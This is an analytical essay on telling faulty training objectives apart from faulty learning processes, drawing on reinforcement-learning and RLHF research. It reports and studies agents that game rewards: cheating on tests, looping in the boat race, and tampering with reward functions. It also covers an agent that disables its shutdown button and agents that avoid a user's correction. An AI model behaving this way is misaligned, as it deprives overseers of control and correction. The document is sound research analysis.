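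Further training on shuffled questions had mixed results. In two of three runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A on about 84 per cent of a small set of exam questions from other subjects.

When later training data fit more than one generalization, earlier training can determine which one a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two copies of a Llama model on different documents. One set attributed certain tastes in cheese to a preference for affordable things, and the other attributed them to a preference for American culture. They then trained both copies on the same statements about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art, transport and clothes, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

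It is less clear how long such an influence lasts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a related experiment with documents about misaligned AI. The documents' effects tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason, and did not carry over to more realistic tests.

Training on correct final answers can also reinforce bad reasoning. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one faulty test, and told it to pass the tests even if it had to cheat. They kept only the honest solutions and trained the model on them with the instruction to cheat removed. The model then cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind. About a third of the honest solutions came with reasoning that stated an intention to pass the tests, and training had reinforced that reasoning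 along with the code. When the researchers left the original instruction in place during training, cheating fell. They think this procedure is almost certainly not why leading models cheat.

### Was the specification incomplete?

Designers choose the training situations as well as the reward, so one could say that CoinRun's designers specified the task badly. Wentworth's *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* makes the general argument that if any policy does well in training and badly in use, the training objective and environment together are a poor substitute for what the designers want. Always running right earns the maximum reward on CoinRun's training levels, so even perfect optimisation on those levels would not rule out this policy.

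The reward function was correct wherever the coin was placed. With the coin in the middle of a level, it still gave 10 for touching the coin and nothing for reaching the wall. Langosco and colleagues point out that a model exploiting a faulty reward scores highly while it misbehaves, whereas their agent scored poorly on the reward it was trained on. Changing the reward function would not have helped if the new one gave the same rewards on every training level, but moving the coin in a few of those levels did help, without any change to the reward function.

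CoinRun's objective is therefore correct over all possible levels, but not over the training levels alone. The dispute is about whether the choice of levels is part of the specification, and Wentworth later accepted that it is also reasonable to treat errors of generalisation separately. Treating them separately is useful in practice because the designer then looks at the training levels instead of the formula for the objective.

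The reply is weaker when human judgement replaces a formula. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have trained mostly on innocent questions, where giving an informative answer was always right. But during training, OpenAI told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they might have approved of the advice, in which case the feedback itself was wrong. One of the model's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed on such questions, and Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided.

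## How to tell learning-process harm from a wrong objective

The disputes over CoinRun and InstructGPT both depend on whether the reward matched what the designers wanted, which outsiders have to guess. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) removed the guesswork in *AI Safety Gridworlds* by building small grid games with two scores. The agent learns from a visible reward, and the researchers also compute a performance score, hidden from the agent, that measures what they want. They call a game a specification problem if the two scoring rules differ, and a robustness problem if the rules are identical but something else makes it hard to do well.

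The researchers' boat race is a specification problem. The designers want the agent to complete laps around a track, but it earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the clockwise direction. It can earn just as much by stepping back and forth over one arrow, and both algorithms the researchers trained did this.

In the whisky game, the reward is correct. A gold coin is worth 50 points, each step costs 1, and a flask of whisky near the start is worth 5. Drinking the whisky raises the agent's exploration rate to 90 per cent, so it moves mostly at random and takes much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow, a neural-network version of Q-learning, drank the whisky. When Leike and colleagues gave it Sarsa's update rule and kept the same reward, it learned to walk around the flask. Q-learning values the whisky as if the agent could walk straight to the gold afterwards, which is the same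 mistake it makes on the cliff.

The two scores classify the problem an agent faces, not the cause of a particular failure. ROME's reward was misspecified by this standard because it did not account for mining, which a hidden score would have penalised. But the reward may not have caused the mining, so a diagnosis must also establish whether the gap in the objective led to the failure.

### Dividing up the loss

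A designer can, in principle, measure how much harm each fault causes. Let T(π) be the loss of policy π under the true objective. Let π* be the best policy by that standard, π_W the policy that perfectly optimises the written objective, and π̂ the policy that training produces. Then

T(π̂) − T(π*) = [T(π_W) − T(π*)] + [T(π̂) − T(π_W)]

The bracket with π* is the loss from the wrong objective, and the bracket with π̂ is everything else. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, describe the standard way to divide up the rest:

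- Approximation error arises because the model cannot represent the ideal policy.
- Estimation error arises because the training data differ from the world.
- Optimisation error arises because training does not find the best policy for its data.

In an invented example, a program decides which patients a clinic should call back, and the true loss is the number of illnesses the program misses per 10,000 patients.

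| Policy | Illnesses missed | Added loss | Source of the added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| best possible | 20 | | |
| perfect optimiser of the written objective | 50 | 30 | wrong objective |
| best that the model can represent | 60 | 10 | approximation |
| best fit to the clinic's records | 75 | 15 | estimation |
| what training produced | 90 | 15 | optimisation |

The program misses 70 more illnesses than it has to, 30 because of its objective and 40 for other reasons.

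Maier and colleagues measure the three errors on the written objective and treat each as zero or more. But optimisation error can be negative even there, because a training run that stops early sometimes does better on new data than one that fits its training data perfectly. Any of the three can be negative when measured on the true loss. If training had produced a program that missed only 45 illnesses, the learning process would have contributed −5, because its flaws would have undone some of the damage from a bad objective, and better training would have made the program worse.

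The lock-in on the worse of two options is an optimisation error, because the learner could represent the best policy and every reward was accurate. Maier and colleagues classify failures like CoinRun's as estimation error, because many different policies fit a limited set of training situations.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a failure that begins with approximation error. A model receives 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one, minus β times its distance from the starting model. The ideal policy gives only valid answers, in the same proportions as the starting model did. If the network cannot represent that policy, training can only produce one that the network can represent. Suppose a varied policy gives valid answers 95 per cent of the time at a distance of 1, and a narrow policy, which repeats a few safe answers, gives them 99 per cent of the time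 at a distance of 5. The narrow policy scores higher at any β below 0.01, so the model loses most of its variety for a small gain in validity.

The division has three limitations. It measures only the finished policy, so Q-learning on the cliff has zero error of every kind once its random moves stop, despite its falls during training. It also assumes that the data stay the same whatever the system does, but patrols and recommenders affect the data they collect. Finally, if several policies optimise the written objective equally well, π_W could be any of them. In the boat race, the loss from the wrong objective is zero if π_W is the policy that goes around the track and large if it is the one that steps back and forth.

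### Three tests

This calculation requires a perfect optimiser, which nobody has, and intuition is a poor substitute. *Pop quiz* describes an informal survey of more than ten full-time alignment researchers. Most blamed the objective after reading a short description of a failure, but nearly all blamed what the model had learned after reading a longer description of the same failure. The post concludes that sorting failures into these two kinds is misguided. Three tests give better evidence than intuition, though each can mislead.

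Designers can first ask whether perfectly optimising the written objective would cause the harm. If it would, the objective is wrong. A perfect cliff walker never falls, so a learner's falls must have a cause other than the objective. This test gives no answer when harmful and harmless policies tie for the best score, and the update rule may then determine which one is learned. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, REINFORCE and GRPO with small enough steps eventually put all the probability on one option, even when several are equally good.

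The answer also depends on which situations the optimiser has to be perfect in, as the dispute over CoinRun's training levels showed. *Outer vs inner misalignment* suggests asking about causes instead. Once an agent has stopped training, the reward it would have received in a new situation cannot influence it, so its behaviour there must come from the rewards it did receive and how it generalises.

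Another test is to score the harmful behaviour and a safe alternative on the written objective. If the harmful behaviour scores worse, the objective favours the safe one. Leike and colleagues call robustness problems self-correcting because an agent that overcame them would earn more reward, whereas an agent has no incentive to fix a faulty reward. They therefore suggest giving specification higher priority in safety research.

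However, a learner with an incentive to correct its behavior may still fail to do so. The learner that locked in the worse option would gain one more point per round by switching, but it almost never tries the option that would reveal this. An agent that has fallen into a trap cannot get out.

The comparison also depends on timing and the model's ability. Cooperating in the recommender game lowers the score now but raises it later. Bluffing in the Datalog puzzles raises the score only for a model that often fails to write a valid list.

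The most direct test is for designers to hold the objective fixed and change the algorithm, the exploration schedule or the data, then hold those fixed and change the objective. The whisky game is a clear example, because changing one update rule removed the harm. A much smaller change would also have worked, since Leike and colleagues note that Rainbow quickly learns to avoid the whisky if each update uses the rewards from three steps instead of one.

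Their off-switch game shows how this experiment can mislead. The agent has to pass through a square that shuts it down half the time, but it can take a detour to press a button that disables the shutdown. The designers want the agent to leave the button alone, but pressing it earns more reward. An algorithm called A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow, another algorithm, did not, as long as its updates used the action that took place during a shutdown rather than the one it had chosen. Someone who only compared the algorithms would conclude that A2C was at fault. But a perfect optimiser would also press the button, so the fault is in the reward, and Rainbow behaves well because it fails to exploit that reward.

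*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* proposes an update rule with a similar effect. If one option gives a reward of 10 and another gives 100, a learner using this rule still sometimes chooses the 10. Always choosing the 100 would maximise reward, so the rule prevents the collapse by making the learner maximise reward less completely.

Changing the objective can lead to the opposite mistake. In the two-option problem, a natural-gradient learner without a baseline can lock in the worse option if the rewards are 2 and 1, but not if they are 0.5 and −0.5. An engineer who made that change might conclude that the old rewards were wrong, even though the change affected only the updates and left the goal the same.

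### The nine cases

The table applies the tests to the cases in the earlier sections. The fourth column gives a change to the algorithm, the schedule or the data that reduced the harm.

| Case | Would perfect optimisation cause the harm? | Score of the harmful behaviour | Change that reduced the harm | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMO trials | no | lower | adaptive urn instead of balanced blocks | learning process |
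| agent that must try everything | no | lower | a mentor who explores | learning process |
| ROME's mining | it could | equal | none published | **undecided** |
| two-option lock-in | no | lower | a higher baseline | learning process |
| lost refusals | it could | equal | filtered or more distinct pairs | **undecided** |
| overconfidence and silence | no | lower | no division; easier questions | learning process |
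| predictive policing | only if the records misstate crime | less accurate | discounting what patrols find | **undecided** in real cities |
| recommender | not for the present reward; yes for the outer selection | lower now, higher later | no outer loop | **undecided** |
| CoinRun | not over all levels; it could on the training levels | equal in training, lower elsewhere | moving the coin in some levels | **undecided** |

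More evidence would settle some of the undecided cases. ROME's developers could publish the rewards that the mining episodes received, and a city could compare its police records with an independent survey of crime.

The facts about the lost refusals are fairly clear, but the harm has no single cause because it required both the loss function and the update.

No experiment can settle the recommender or CoinRun, because people who agree on every result can still disagree about what belongs to the objective.

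### A penalty that could be method or objective

The same kind of disagreement can arise over one term in a formula, such as RLHF's penalty, of weight β, for leaving the starting model. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B by 60 to 40, but the starting model gives A only 10 per cent of the probability and B the other 90. At β = 1, a formula from Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, gives the trained model's share for A:

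(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 14 per cent

The trained model still gives the less popular answer 86 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes a perfect reward model, a language model that can represent any policy, and training that finds the exact optimum. These assumptions make approximation, estimation and optimisation error zero, yet Xiao and colleagues call the distortion an "algorithmic bias".

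Other weights replace 0.60 and 0.40 with their values raised to the power 1/β:

| Penalty weight β | Share of answer A |
|---|---|
| no penalty | 100% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 87% |
| 0.156 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 14% |
| extremely large | 10% |

A heavy penalty preserves the starting model's tendencies, while a light one exaggerates the majority's preference. The weight of 0.156 reproduces the 60–40 split only for this question. If the starting model had given A a 50 per cent probability, the same weight would have raised it to about 93 per cent.

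*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers usually choose weights between 0.01 and 0.1. At a weight of 0.1, an 80–20 preference becomes 99.9999 per cent if the starting model is evenly divided. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form, in which the model ignores the minority altogether. The starting model can also cause this collapse. When they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the starting model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, even though the reward model rated the two much more evenly.

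There is a good case for treating the penalty as part of the method. Xiao and colleagues explain that developers add it to keep training from exploiting errors in the reward model. Maier and colleagues argue that designers need all such terms only because data and computing power are limited. The penalty's usefulness also depends on conditions, as a tool's does. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that it preserves variety if the starting model is already capable, but can hinder learning if that model is weak.

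There is also a case for counting the penalty as part of the objective, since it appears in the formula that training maximises and changes which policy is best. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* treats the reward, the starting model, and the type and weight of the penalty as jointly defining the target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) interprets the penalty as an economic adjustment cost for departing from a baseline. That cost belongs in the objective if departing really is costly.

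Measuring the distance from the starting model in the opposite direction does not prevent the collapse. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that with this reversed penalty, the combined share of all other strategies is at most β(1 − s)/Δ, where s is the best strategy's share in the starting model and Δ is its lead in reward over the next best. With β = 0.01, s = 0.10 and Δ = 0.2, the best strategy ends up with a share of at least 95 per cent.

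Whether the 14 per cent counts as learning-process harm depends on the goal as well as on the status of the penalty.

| | Goal: match people's 60–40 split | Goal: give the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty is part of the objective | optimum is 14%, so the objective is wrong | optimum is 14%, so the objective is wrong |
| Penalty is only a method | optimum is 100%, so the objective is wrong | optimum is 100%, so the objective is correct and the method causes the harm |

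This is a learning-process harm in only one of the four combinations. If the goal was to match people's preferences, the objective was wrong with or without the penalty, because maximising the reward alone turns even a 51–49 preference into 100–0. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* likewise attributes mode collapse to maximising expected reward, and argues that weak exploration and weak penalties don't fully explain it.

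Matching the split among raters is not always the right goal. A restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know what share of its customers wants each. But if a question has one correct answer and each rater has a 60 per cent chance of recognising it, a model that copies the 60–40 split is wrong 40 per cent of the time. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for questions without a single correct answer. Slocum and colleagues add that raters disagreed about 37 per cent of the time in the data they used, and that much of this was probably random error. When disagreement comes from random error, favouring the majority cancels out the mistakes.

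Variety can help even when a problem has only one correct answer. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem for which 60 per cent of the preferred solutions use classical methods and 40 per cent use coordinates. If only coordinates work, a model that has learned to use only classical methods will fail however many times it tries.

Xiao and colleagues also changed the objective while keeping the same algorithm, PPO. They replaced the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model with −log π(y), a bonus for unlikely responses. Maximising the reward plus this bonus makes each response's probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, which gives exactly 60–40 in the example. With the penalty removed entirely, a small model produced text that did not read like human writing. A compromise kept the penalty only for responses to which the starting model gave a low probability.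 This reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

The smaller mismatch is evidence that the formula caused some of the distortion. The unreadable text is evidence that the penalty was also useful as a method, so the experiment supports both readings. Slocum and colleagues separate the penalty's two roles by giving variety a weight α and closeness to the starting model a weight β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, answer A would get about 55 per cent. In practice, their models did best with less variety than proportional matching requires.

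### Relabelling the cost of learning

A critic can go further and blame every learning-process harm on a wrong objective. In another game by Leike and colleagues, a robot must cross an island without touching the water, which would break it. They class this as a robustness problem, so the reward and the hidden score are the same. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. The researchers wanted the robot to stay dry "even during learning", but the score for a finished policy doesn't cover what happens in training. The critic can argue that the designers cared about harm done during learning and left it out of the objective. By the same argument, the objective of the ECMO trials should have included the deaths of their own patients, and the cliff walker's score should include every fall in training.

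The critic is partly right. Regret is already an objective that counts reward lost during learning, and by that measure Q-learning with constant exploration does worse than Sarsa on the cliff. Whether people blame the objective or the learning process also depends on the system. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* gives the example of an AI that must not kidnap anyone. People feel that the designers of a narrow system shouldn't have to write this into the reward, but they may expect it from the designers of a fully general one. The post recommends deciding in advance what the reward function and the training process are each responsible for.

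But the relabelled objective may be impossible to learn without the same harm. Suppose the island's designers subtract 1,000 points each time the robot enters the water, both during training and afterwards. A robot that learns only from its rewards discovers this penalty by entering the water. Until then, its experience is the same under both objectives, so the same algorithm behaves the same way. Making the penalty larger does not help, just as it did not help with the fatal lever.

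The robot needs information from another source, and the island game provides it by reporting the robot's distance from the nearest water. An agent built to use that reading could stay dry from its first step, but both algorithms ignored it because neither could handle such a constraint. There is a good practical reason to keep calling this a learning-process harm: the fix is a different algorithm, and a designer who accepted the critic's label would probably keep adjusting the penalty instead.

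This reply does not work for every case. In a properly sealed sandbox, where a miner uses only some computing time, a coding agent could learn a penalty for mining. The agent can learn the relabelled objective there with little harm, and a designer who leaves out the penalty has made a mistake about the objective.

In other cases, some harm would remain whatever the objective or the algorithm. Suppose one treatment saves 80 per cent of patients and another saves 20, and nobody has any idea which is which. Whatever rule the doctors use, the first patient has an even chance of getting the worse treatment, so the expected loss is 0.3 lives compared with giving the better one. The doctors can avoid that loss only by learning more before they treat the first patient.

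### Agents that can influence their own objective

All three tests assume that the objective stays fixed while the agent learns. Some agents have to learn the objective itself, for example by asking people what they want, while also earning reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares such an agent to a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The parent's answer becomes the child's objective. The example assumes that banking is easier than medicine, so success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1.

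If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", then choosing whom to ask means choosing an objective. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning process riggable. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions that the agent might adopt after a history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if

Σ P(h | π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π, so that the agent cannot change on average what it will learn. A process is uninfluenceable, which is stricter, if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot alter. This would hold if the parents always agreed, because asking either one would only reveal an answer that already existed.

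An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Either way, the reward is equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program does best by swapping the rewards and then losing.

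Armstrong and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on a small grid containing both parents, and a pile of money and a stethoscope that represented two careers. An agent lost 0.1 points for each step, and gave the careers equal weight if it had asked neither parent. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. They compared each agent with a "counterfactual" agent whose objective was the answer she would give if the agent walked straight to her.

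| Parents' answers | What the agent learned to do | Reward by its own objective | Reward by the correct objective | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mother banker, father doctor | ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| both doctor | take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| all four combinations equally likely | ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

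When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent scored highest on its own objective by never asking. Without an answer, it still gave banking half the weight, so the money was worth 5 points, minus 0.1 for the step. If it had asked, it could have scored at most 1 point.

The tests give no clear answer in this case. An agent that perfectly optimised its own objective would take the money without asking, while one that perfectly optimised the correct objective would fetch the stethoscope. The harmful behaviour therefore scores higher on the agent's objective and lower on the correct one. Designers also cannot hold the objective fixed while they change the learning process, because the process produces the objective. Armstrong and colleagues point out that no one can tell whether the process is riggable even from the complete formula for the reward the agent expects.

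Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion with a game about rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The agent can get the function corrected by visiting the user, or change it directly by stepping on two special squares. An agent that maximises the reward it receives sets the reward for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects everything. This would be good play in an ordinary description of the game, and it counts as tampering only because people interpret those two squares as part of the reward function.

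The choice of algorithm can determine which objective the agent ends up with. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that plan using their current reward function. An agent that takes into account that a correction would change its later actions avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks, while one that ignores this accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of Sarsa may naturally behave like the first agent and Q-learning like the second.

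One remedy is to define the objective so that the agent can't influence it. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the reward itself. If the instruction instead refers to what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, writing its own reward gains it nothing. The counterfactual agent in the table works on this principle. Everitt and colleagues describe agents that treat people's feedback as evidence about a fixed goal, and so have a reason to make the feedback more informative rather than more favourable.

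Both remedies make the agent harder to correct. An agent that follows a counterfactual objective may ignore a real correction that people would not have made in the imagined case. An agent that treats feedback as evidence may wrongly dismiss a correction if its designers misjudged how feedback relates to what people want. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Developers who want to keep correcting a system's goals during use will therefore often be unable to tell a fault in its objective from a fault in how it learned.
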